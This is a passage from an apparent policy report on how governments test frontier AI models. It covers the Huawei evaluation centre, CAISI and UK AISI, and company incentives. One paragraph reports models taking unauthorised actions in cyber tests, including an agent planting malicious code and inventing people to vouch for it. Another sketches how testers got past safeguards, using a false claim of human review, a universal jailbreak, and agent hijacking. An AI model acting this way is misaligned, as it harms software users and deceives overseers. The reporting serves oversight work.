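### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Frontier AI developers guard their models as trade secrets, and Britain has long experience of inspecting a company's secrets without a licensing law. BT, the country's largest telephone company, gave Huawei a major contract in 2005. Officials didn't tell ministers until 2006, which shocked the parliamentary committee that later investigated. In 2010 the government persuaded Huawei to open an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared British staff would look for weaknesses in its equipment.

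Huawei paid all of the centre's costs and employed its staff. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) called this a "self-policing arrangement" and recommended that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, employ the staff instead. Telecoms companies could choose whether to use the centre, and only three of the five with Huawei equipment did. Huawei did not begin releasing all the code the centre needed until March 2012, more than a year after the centre opened.

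The UK government kept the evaluation centre's staff on Huawei's payroll. Its review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), argued that employees could see Huawei's code and question its engineers freely, while Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would restrict outsiders. The review strengthened supervision instead. GCHQ would lead the appointment of senior staff, auditors would check the centre's independence every year, and an oversight board with a chair from GCHQ and a deputy chair from Huawei would report to the National Security Adviser.

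In its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board advised that the centre's work had provided assurance that any national security risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its *Annual Report 2018*, the board could offer "only limited assurance", mainly because the centre could not prove that it was inspecting the right software.

The centre inspected source code, the readable text that programmers write. The telephone networks' equipment ran binary code, which a build process produces from source code. To check that the binary came from the source code they had inspected, inspectors needed to build that code themselves and get the same binary that the networks were running. They couldn't, because Huawei's build process didn't give consistent results. Huawei's headquarters had also sent only part of the source code for some products, and it included more when it sent the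 code again.

Progress was slow. The *Annual Report 2020* states that by then the centre had matched source code to binaries for eight product builds. Four British networks were using five different versions of one Huawei 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each version.

The inspections were still productive. With about 40 staff, the centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019. It found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line broadband, and network operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. Huawei introduced another major flaw while fixing those, so the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, made it rewrite the code. The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not think the Chinese state had planted them.

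The centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. In rare cases, as in 2019, it withheld the full details from Huawei until British networks had dealt with the danger. AI testers may want a similar rule, because a hospital may need to hear about Heron before the public does.

Huawei proved better at fixing particular flaws than at preventing new ones. The *Annual Report 2019* recorded "no material progress" on the previous year's problems. The *Annual Report 2021* found that Huawei had dealt with every vulnerability the centre reported during 2020, but that its engineering quality had not improved overall. It also noted that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to test. After a decade of deep access, Britain understood the risk in detail but had gained little control over the company.

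The government eventually forced Huawei out of Britain's 5G networks, but it needed a new law to do so, and its main reason was different. American sanctions in 2020 cut Huawei off from chip technology it had relied on, and the NCSC advised the government that the NCSC could no longer manage the security of the altered products. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, the government ordered 35 network operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

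### What changes when the product is an AI model

A crash rating stays useful for years because the car changes little, but an AI developer can change a model overnight. Testers could keep a digital fingerprint of the parameters they examined and use it to check whether the released model is the one they tested, which would solve part of the Huawei problem. The fingerprint won't reveal new tools or filters. To track those, testers need a rule like the one for voting machines, with a list of changes the developer must report and a decision each time on whether to test again.

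Star ratings also work partly because the buyer rides in the car. The hospital that Heron attacks may never have bought anything from Heron's developer, and some customers would pay extra for a model that is good at breaking into computers. Safety ratings can cover people other than the buyer. Euro NCAP scores cars on how well they protect pedestrians, and *The correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real life crashes and Euro NCAP pedestrian test results* found that those scores predicted injuries in Sweden between 2003 and 2010. On roads with speed limits up to 50 kilometres per hour, the average risk of serious permanent impairment was 38% lower for pedestrians hit by two-star cars than for those hit by one-star cars. But a rating like this works only if someone other than the ordinary customer cares about it. For AI, that might be an insurer, or a government that refuses to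 buy badly rated models, much as many states refuse uncertified voting machines.

NHTSA can publish its procedures because a carmaker that studies them still has to build a car that protects the dummy. A developer that gets hold of a dangerous-capability test could train its model to refuse those exact questions without removing the underlying ability. NIST addresses this problem by keeping the data secret and running the software itself. That is harder with a frontier model because it often runs only on its developer's computers, where the developer could record every question.

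The lack of an agreed standard will probably take longest to fix. Crash testers can compare star ratings with police records of injuries, and face recognition tests have known correct answers. AI testers don't yet have a record linking a model's scores to the harm it later did, and even their methods are unsettled. In August 2026, NIST was still collecting comments on a draft document for people who run AI evaluations or use the results (NIST, 2026). A government can start testing before it has a standard, as long as it records its results so that someone can later check them against real incidents.

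| Programme | What carries over to AI | What fails to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | An unfinished review holds back the release | It relies on a licensing law and on agreed ways to measure benefit and harm |
| Car crash ratings | Testers choose the products, publish the results and make the tests harder as scores rise | Testers can't buy an unreleased model, and the people at risk are often not the customers |
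| Face recognition tests | Testers keep the data secret and run the software on their own computers | The tasks have right answers, and many frontier models run only on the developer's computers |
| Voting machine certification | Large buyers can make a voluntary certificate necessary, and manufacturers must report changes | AI models change much more often, and there are no agreed guidelines to certify them against |
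| Pentagon operational tests | The law can require a test and a report while leaving the decision to others | The Pentagon is the customer and can refuse to buy, whereas most AI customers are private |
| Huawei evaluation centre | State-supervised staff can examine company secrets and check that the tested version is the one in use | Inspectors can read source code for flaws, but nobody can reliably read a model's abilities from its parameters |

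## Where to place the testing body and whom it answers to

An AI testing body needs a place in government and, like the Pentagon's weapons testers and the Huawei centre, someone to answer to. It could sit in a standards agency, a science ministry, or an intelligence or defence agency, or a legislature could set it up as an independent body. The choice affects whom it can hire, what secrets it can see, who trusts it, and how easily politicians can interfere with its results.

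### Four homes compared

A standards agency such as NIST specialises in measurement and has little reason to favour one company over another. *‘It feels like early COVID’*, an August 2026 CNN report by Gold, found that much of the industry wants CAISI to be the government's main point of contact because of its expertise and existing agreements. But NIST doesn't gather intelligence, so its testers have to get classified knowledge from agencies that do. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, whose mission is to promote economic growth, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that this mission could sometimes conflict with safety.

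A science ministry can have a sharper version of the same conflict. Before the British government broke up DSIT, the department was responsible for both UK AISI and helping the AI industry grow. In its 2026–27 budget memorandum, DSIT (2026) listed growth first among its priorities and planned to buy shares in AI start-ups. A minister who is trying to attract an AI company may not want testers to embarrass it. But an enthusiastic minister can find money and computers quickly, without a new law.

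Intelligence agencies already have the relevant classified information. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking for the United States, employs skilled hackers and knows how attackers work. But it hires only American citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. Gold reports that some officials want to route testing through the NSA, while others say only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

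Companies may also hesitate to give an unreleased model to the military. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 because the company wouldn't drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a federal judge called the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. Secrecy doesn't keep politics out either, since the Brennan Center also describes a politically motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025.

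Neither Britain nor the United States has an independent statutory body for testing AI. A statute could fix such a body's duties, give it a right to classified information and let it pay more than the civil service does. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress could create and fund one in America, which might take years. A statute also doesn't guarantee staff, as the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office showed.

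| Home | Technical hiring | Classified knowledge | Trust of companies | Trust of the public | Protection from political direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency | Attracts scientists, but on government pay | Must borrow it | High | Fairly high, if it publishes | Weak without a statute |
| Science ministry | Good while ministers keep funding it | Must borrow it | Fairly high | Mixed, because it also promotes the industry | Weak |
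| Intelligence or defence agency | Strong on hacking, from a narrow pool | Has it already | Mixed | Low, because outsiders can't check its work | Weak |
| Independent statutory body | Depends on the pay rules in the statute | Needs a legal right to it | Untested | Potentially the highest | Strongest, though its budget is still exposed |

A government with the votes to pass a law should probably choose a statutory body. One that must start without a law would do better with a standards agency or a ministry than with an intelligence agency. Testers outside an intelligence agency can get access to classified information through cleared staff and formal partnerships, but an intelligence agency would find it much harder to win public trust.

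### CAISI in the Commerce Department

Nobody in the federal government has to listen to CAISI's results, as Transformer reports. The agency has also had trouble keeping a leader.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Burns was out after four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in, partly because of its antipathy toward Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still going through the hiring paperwork when the department picked Chris Fall instead, and an official said only that it had decided to go in another direction. No rule required anyone to give a reason. The two accounts are compatible, since the White House could have prompted the department's change of mind.

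Fall resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

The agency lost influence over the same months. Gold reports that the White House told CAISI to stop communicating publicly and to stay out of interagency meetings. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer found that the test results had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

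The White House then moved to oversee CAISI more directly. On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the officials' move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

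In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former government officials, but it fits the October report. Critics fear political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

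The second group has a point, because CAISI's distance from the White House didn't protect it. It lost a director, and senior officials made a major decision about a model with little regard for its tests. There is also no public evidence that the White House has changed a test result. But under an informal arrangement, outsiders would struggle to find out if it did. An official could phone to ask for softer wording, and neither Congress nor the company would see the original.

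### UK AISI beside it

Britain's institute is much larger, although British companies build few of the models it tests.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | NIST, in the Commerce Department | The Cabinet Office since July 2026, previously DSIT |
| Yearly budget | About $15 million | £66 million (about $89 million), with an additional £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | Roughly 30 | About 200, more than 100 of them technical |
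| Head | NIST's director, acting since July 2026 | Henry de Zoete, named in August 2026, as co-leader with the chief research officer |
| Pay | Most career federal salaries stop a little below $200,000 | £100,000–£162,500 for the director |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own |

Published comparisons of the CAISI and UK AISI budgets differ because only some count a loan to CAISI. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure according to the Associated Press. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, so it puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports Britain's extra £120 million.

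The director's salary listed in the UK AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*, is well below what leading AI companies pay senior researchers. The institute can also offer benefits such as early access to unreleased models and priority use of a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which probably help it recruit people who could earn more elsewhere.

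A bigger team also seems to find more vulnerabilities. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is only rough evidence, because companies choose what to publish and CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

UK AISI relies on other parts of government for classified knowledge. Its partners include the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director in autumn 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. He returned to GCHQ when de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security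 Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). A secondment like this gives a civilian body someone who knows what to request from the intelligence agencies, without putting those agencies in charge.

UK AISI is also close to political power. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer while also serving as the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This helps explain why ministers listen to the institute. Leung's appointment is public, unlike CAISI's reported link to the White House, so Parliament at least knows whom to question. But no statute would protect the testers if a prime minister wanted to suppress a finding.

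Ministers can also disrupt the body without meaning to. Andy Burnham announced the end of DSIT the day after becoming prime minister. Creating or merging a department costs about £15 million upfront and much more in lost productivity, according to Institute for Government figures cited in Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Technology companies complained that the change would distract officials for at least a year.

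Some critics worry more about influence from industry than from ministers. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned against superficial checks that would give AI systems a "clean chit", and called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Testers can't be fully insulated while they depend on companies to hand over their models, but a government can still stop companies from funding the testers or editing their conclusions.

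### Separating the standard-setter from the assessor

Executive Order 14409 gives the director of the NSA authority both to set the classified threshold of cyber capability and to decide which models cross it. Developers in the voluntary programme are then asked to give the government up to 30 days of access to any model that crosses it.

Suppose the threshold is breaking into a defended network without help in at least half of attempts, and Heron succeeds in 9 out of 20. An official who thinks Heron is dangerous could count a partial break-in as a success, while one under pressure to leave the developer alone could make sure nobody looks at the result again. Either choice might be defensible, but nobody outside the agency would know about it.

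The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also raises the problem of honest mistakes, which no outsider with the right expertise is in a position to catch. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres are run by universities or non-profits and work mainly for the government. It names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre at MITRE, a non-profit that does national security research. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

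Under this plan, a research centre would assess the model, and cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The government already buys cloud computing in a similar way, with outside assessors checking a service and officials deciding whether to authorise it.

The Federation concedes that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. Time may be the harder problem, because the government has to classify a model before its 30 days of access begin. A slow assessor could therefore delay the release, and in a voluntary programme an impatient company could leave.

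The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them, and the NSA itself sponsors one of the four. A centre that often contradicted the agency might worry about losing its next contract.

There is a reasonable case for keeping both jobs in one agency. Fewer people would see the secret test and the unreleased model. The team that wrote the threshold would know what it was meant to catch, and ministers would know who was responsible if something went wrong. Skilled testers are also scarce, so splitting them up could produce two weak teams.

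These are good reasons to let one agency make the first decision quickly, but they don't justify leaving its decisions unchecked. As a compromise, the NSA could decide clear cases alone, and a research centre could later re-mark a random sample of them. Close results, such as Heron's 9 out of 20, would go immediately to the centre, which would have perhaps seven days to review them. Most companies would face no extra delay, and NSA staff would know that the centre might review any of their decisions.

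### Rules to write down

Whichever home a government chooses, it can protect the testers with a few written rules.

The head should serve a fixed term of about five years, starting on the day the government announces the appointment. If the term started later, officials could drop the appointee before the paperwork was finished, as they apparently did with Burns. UK AISI's advertisement for its director gives a minimum term of three years, but only as an expectation that binds neither side. A stronger rule would allow dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity and require written reasons.

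American courts may not uphold that rule. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the federal consumer finance agency. Congress could instead require the president to give it reasons before a dismissal, and have a career deputy take over automatically. But a president might not comply. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

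Funding should cover at least three years and have its own line in the budget. DSIT had a settlement for day-to-day spending that ran to 2028–29, which is long enough to hire people and build tests. But the money belonged to the department, and ministers could move it between programmes during the year. CAISI's funding is even less secure, since a third of it currently comes from a temporary loan. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million, because House rules stopped members from going higher. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million.

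Rules for staff who move between the testing body and AI companies must be strict enough to prevent favours without driving away the people who know the most. UK AISI's leaders have included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a ban on hiring from developers would have excluded them. The rules could instead require new staff to sell any shares in AI companies and to stay out of tests of a former employer's models for two years. Staff who leave could be required to wait six months before joining a company whose model they had tested. Written rules would also help someone in Burns's position, who could cite them when critics objected to a past job at Anthropic.

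Finally, the testing body should report directly to the legislature. In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why CAISI had lost two leaders (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). But a letter from one member of the minority party doesn't oblige a department to answer. A statute could require the body's head to testify twice a year and to send a named committee a full report, including a classified annex, that no minister may edit.

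The same statute could require that any request from outside the testing body to change a test, a finding or a release date be made in writing, with a copy to the committee. The White House could still give CAISI instructions, but Congress would learn about them from those copies and not have to rely on anonymous former officials.

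## Why companies take part and why they hold back

A testing body that can't require companies to hand over their models depends on them deciding that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Companies that take part gain expertise, some credibility and perhaps protection from officials who might otherwise disrupt a release. But testing takes time and money and means giving up some control over their secrets, and a rival that skips the test may avoid all of these drawbacks.

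### What companies gain

Testing lets companies benefit from classified government knowledge that they can't buy. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. It then gave the company a list of warning signs at a classification level the company's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that flags suspicious conversations. On hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, it mistook some conversations about news from the Middle East for weapons queries.

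Much of the work that companies publicly credit to government testers required skill more than secret information, and a private security firm would have charged for it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers got past early safeguards by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the text. They also found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets around a model's safeguards for many kinds of request, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response. CAISI got past the protections of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about half the time by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacks AI agents. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

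The evidence that testing gives companies credibility with customers is thinner. Anthropic lists testing by UK AISI and CAISI among its voluntary commitments, so it presumably expects the testing to improve its reputation. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers considered the model's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Neither fact shows that testing led customers to buy. Customers do have reason to care whether officials might suddenly force a model off the market. Tech Brew reports that a legal start-up sued the government over the loss of Anthropic's Fable model, claiming "existential" harm to its business.

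Government contracts are worth a lot of money. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department and supplied Claude to 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. During the February dispute over the company's limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that nobody doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said his company would work with the Pentagon on its classified network. The dispute showed every AI company how much business it could lose by falling out with officials, but it wasn't about testing, so it doesn't show that a company must submit its models to keep its contracts.

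So far, companies can hope that testing will protect them legally, but they can't count on it. If criminals used Heron to attack a hospital, its developer could cite the government test as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. But if the testers had warned the developer about that danger, the hospital's lawyers could use the test report to argue that the developer knew of the risk.

Companies may also hope that voluntary testing will make a stricter law seem unnecessary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in 2026, and the Commerce Department announced them a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The timing hints at this motive, though the companies had probably been negotiating for longer than a day. Anthropic,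 however, has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

Fear of intervention is the motive with the clearest evidence. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned OpenAI CEO Sam Altman not to release the model publicly without approval. Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", but OpenAI complied.

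CAISI ran more tests, and the full release went ahead on 9 July. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That was legally correct, but less than two weeks before the request to OpenAI, an export-control directive had led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Industry executives have since said that skipping the government's review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later (Ramkumar, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Wall Street Journal, 2026).

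### What companies lose

The most obvious drawback for companies is delay. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that while GPT-5.6 was in limited release, OpenAI complained that the arrangement "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems. Companies do accept delays when they see a reason. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed a frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. But a company can plan around a delay it sets itself, whereas if officials set the delay, it may not know what to tell customers or whether a rival will launch first.

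A review can also interrupt work inside the company. According to reports cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), under the White House's August framework the company would hold the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access while the government reviews it, for up to 30 days. AI companies use their best models to write code and do research, so a month of limited access might harm them more than a late launch.

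Testing also takes up skilled employees' time. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6, and Anthropic was in daily contact with government testers during critical phases of their work. Those testers had copies of Anthropic's models with no protections, and details of how its safeguards worked. A leak of that material could show criminals how to defeat the safeguards, or could save a competitor months of work.

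A company might also regret letting testers in because of what they find. In summer 2026 UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by models during its cyber tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to vouch for it. Weeks later, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Nobody has given a public reason, so the timing may be a coincidence. Still, a testing body that depends on invitations has to consider whether it will lose the next invitation if it publishes an embarrassing result.

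Finally, companies may hold back because their rivals may not take the test. Ramkumar reports that the August framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, which probably means those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit theirs. Chinese developers of open-weight models can release them whenever they like.

### Ball and Frazier's "kick the tires" scheme

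In May 2026 two American policy researchers proposed a way to make these costs smaller and more predictable. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argue that the president probably can't force companies to submit their models. The likeliest legal basis would be the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that President Biden used to require reports on AI tests. Ball and Frazier read its information-gathering powers as a way to find weak points in defence supply chains, and think that compulsory vetting of AI models would stretch them too far. They propose using existing powers and voluntary cooperation:

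1. A company with a model that has materially new capabilities gives it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release.
2. CAISI tests the model with objective evaluations that it has made public, and judges whether release would expose critical infrastructure, government bodies or private organisations to cyber-attack.
3. If it would, CAISI immediately tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American computer networks.
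4. The director of CISA decides whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", the test that Ball and Frazier take from the Homeland Security Act. A significant incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to things such as national security, the economy or public health.
5. If the answer is yes, the director can draw on the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public and private organisations find weaknesses, fix them and watch for attacks.

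The company then releases the model. For a 1 June launch, Heron's developer would hand over the model between 11 and 18 May. CAISI would discover that Heron can break into hospital records, and CISA could pay for experts to help the hospitals. The hospitals would have days rather than months to fix their systems, but they currently get no warning.

The scheme offers companies a short review with a known end and some protection from blame. Ball and Frazier imagine a powerful model appearing days before an election, after which losing candidates claim that hackers used it to change the result. A company that had gone through testing could answer that officials knew what the model could do and had time to prepare. Ball and Frazier also argue that a working voluntary system is the best way to keep a compulsory one "off the table". In return for companies taking part, they want CISA to protect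 information about the models as carefully as it protects private researchers' reports of software flaws.

The fourth step is the least certain. Ball and Frazier think mass release of a model with strong hacking ability would probably qualify as a significant incident. But a release makes many attacks more likely without pointing to any specific one, and a cautious government lawyer might say the law requires more than that. In that case CAISI could still warn the hospitals, but the fund couldn't help them.

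The scheme also doesn't promise that officials will leave a tested model alone. That omission mattered within weeks, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's tested models. Ball and Frazier had not discussed export controls.

### Illustration: should Heron's developer join?

The figures here are invented. Suppose that a forced withdrawal of Heron after launch would cost its developer $1 billion. Testing would delay the launch, at a cost of $100 million, and would use up another $20 million in staff time and other expenses. On these grounds alone, the developer should join if:

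*fall in the chance of forced withdrawal × cost of withdrawal > cost of delay + other costs*

| Fall in the chance of withdrawal | Expected saving | Total cost of testing | Net result | Join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | $150 million | $120 million | Gain of $30 million | Yes |
| 5 percentage points | $50 million | $120 million | Loss of $70 million | No |
| None, because officials ignore the test | $0 | $120 million | Loss of $120 million | No |

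The developer breaks even at a fall of 12 points. If the government worked faster and halved the cost of delay, a fall of just over 7 points would be enough. The developer might also join at 5 points if it expected to gain more than $70 million from fixing flaws the testers found.

The developer's decision depends on how much testing reduces the chance of withdrawal, not on how high that chance is. A developer facing a 20% chance without a test and 5% with one should join, while a developer facing 40% either way has more to fear but no reason to be tested. So if the government intervenes without regard to test results, it weakens the case for taking the next test, however much it frightens the industry.

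Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026 came close to that case. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of testing before launch by the US government, UK AISI and others. The government still issued the directive three days after release. Officials told Fox Business that the company could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply with their concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. If the officials are right, the company's response to their phone calls mattered more than its test results.

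Anthropic responded by offering the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and a large allocation of computing time. This is consistent with self-interest if the company hoped that closer cooperation would protect it better than the earlier tests had. But a company that cooperates for this reason depends on the goodwill of officials, who can withdraw it for reasons unrelated to safety.

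A government can offer companies a benefit for testing by cutting the risk for tested models from 20% to 5%, or it can threaten companies that refuse by leaving that risk at 20% and raising the risk for untested models from 20% to 35%. Both create a 15-point gap and the same incentive to join.

### The companies outside the room

On 4 August 2026 the White House presented its unpublished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. Smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

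Companies that weren't at the briefing complained that they couldn't read the rules. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" even for the companies that attended. Developers of open-weight models appeared to be exempt, but some didn't know whether they could volunteer for testing. They worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved".

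In September, 28 organisations from the left and right warned in a letter that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which the biggest companies shape the rules in their own favour. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. Stan (2026) argues similarly in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a company that knows the thresholds can plan its launch around them, while a newcomer might not learn that its model is covered until an official calls.

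However, Nolan notes that an exemption could help companies trying to catch up, because they would avoid the delay and expense of testing. It is also too early to know whether customers care about testing. If they don't, being excluded does little harm to a small company.

Even open, well-defined rules would somewhat favour large companies, because some testing costs don't shrink with the size of the business. Suppose a small developer would lose $50 million from a withdrawal and $5 million from the delay, the same ratio as for Heron's developer, but would still have to spend $5 million on staff and secure computers. Testing would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of withdrawal by 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for Heron's developer. A government could narrow the gap by paying small companies' testing costs and letting any developer apply. But CAISI has about 30 staff, so an open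 invitation might soon produce a long queue.

### Making it worthwhile without making it compulsory

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it has taken specified precautions. Under Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity safe harbour, a business that follows a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, can use that as a defence if it is sued over a data breach. A safe harbour for AI could give a similar defence to a developer that had its model tested, disclosed what it knew and fixed the serious problems. It should cover only the model version and the dangers that the testers examined. Otherwise, a clean cyber test would shield the company from a claim about chemical weapons.

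A different sort of safe harbour would strengthen the incentive in the illustration more. The government could promise not to force the withdrawal of a tested model over a risk that its testers had already examined and accepted, unless new evidence showed that they were wrong. This would give test results practical force, though it would also make officials nervous about accepting any risk. Either kind of safe harbour would make testing compulsory in practice if going without it became too risky for companies. If courts treated the lack of a test as proof of carelessness, insurers might refuse to cover untested models, and few companies could then afford to release one.

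Purchasing conditions are simpler, and a government can often introduce them without a new law. It could refuse to buy any frontier model that its testers hadn't examined, which is reasonable for software that will handle military or medical records. Companies that don't sell to the government could ignore the rule. But the condition could spread from the product to everyone who deals with its maker. If the Pentagon extended Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic to every company with an untested model, a developer would have to submit to testing or lose a large part of the American market. A purchasing rule should therefore cover only the models that the government uses or that its contractors use on government work.

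Confidentiality guarantees address the fear of leaks. The testing agreement could limit who sees the model, forbid its use for anything except testing, and entitle the company to compensation if officials break the rules. But secrecy also protects officials. If an official asks a company to postpone a launch and the agreement stops the company from telling anyone, nobody outside can see that a voluntary test has turned into an approval process. The guarantee should cover trade secrets and dangerous details, but not requests to delay or change a release.

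None of these would do much about rivals who skip the test. To reach them, a government needs to place a legal duty to test on every company whose models pass a published threshold. Anthropic has called for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. A large company has an interest in putting its competitors under the same burden, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A duty would remove the advantage of refusing, and a sensible threshold would spare small companies with less capable models. The duty would not delay foreign open-weight models, though officials could still download and test them after release.

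Such a duty already makes testing compulsory, and it needs a deadline to keep it from becoming a licensing requirement. If the law gave testers 30 days from receiving a working model, the company could release it on day 31 even if the report wasn't ready, unless officials used a separate legal power to stop it.

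## Choosing which models to test, how early, and which government goes first

CAISI has about 30 staff, and the largest developers each release several models a year, so it can't test them all. It needs a trigger, meaning a fact about a model or its developer that qualifies the model for testing. It also needs to learn that fact early enough to finish testing before release.

### Four possible triggers

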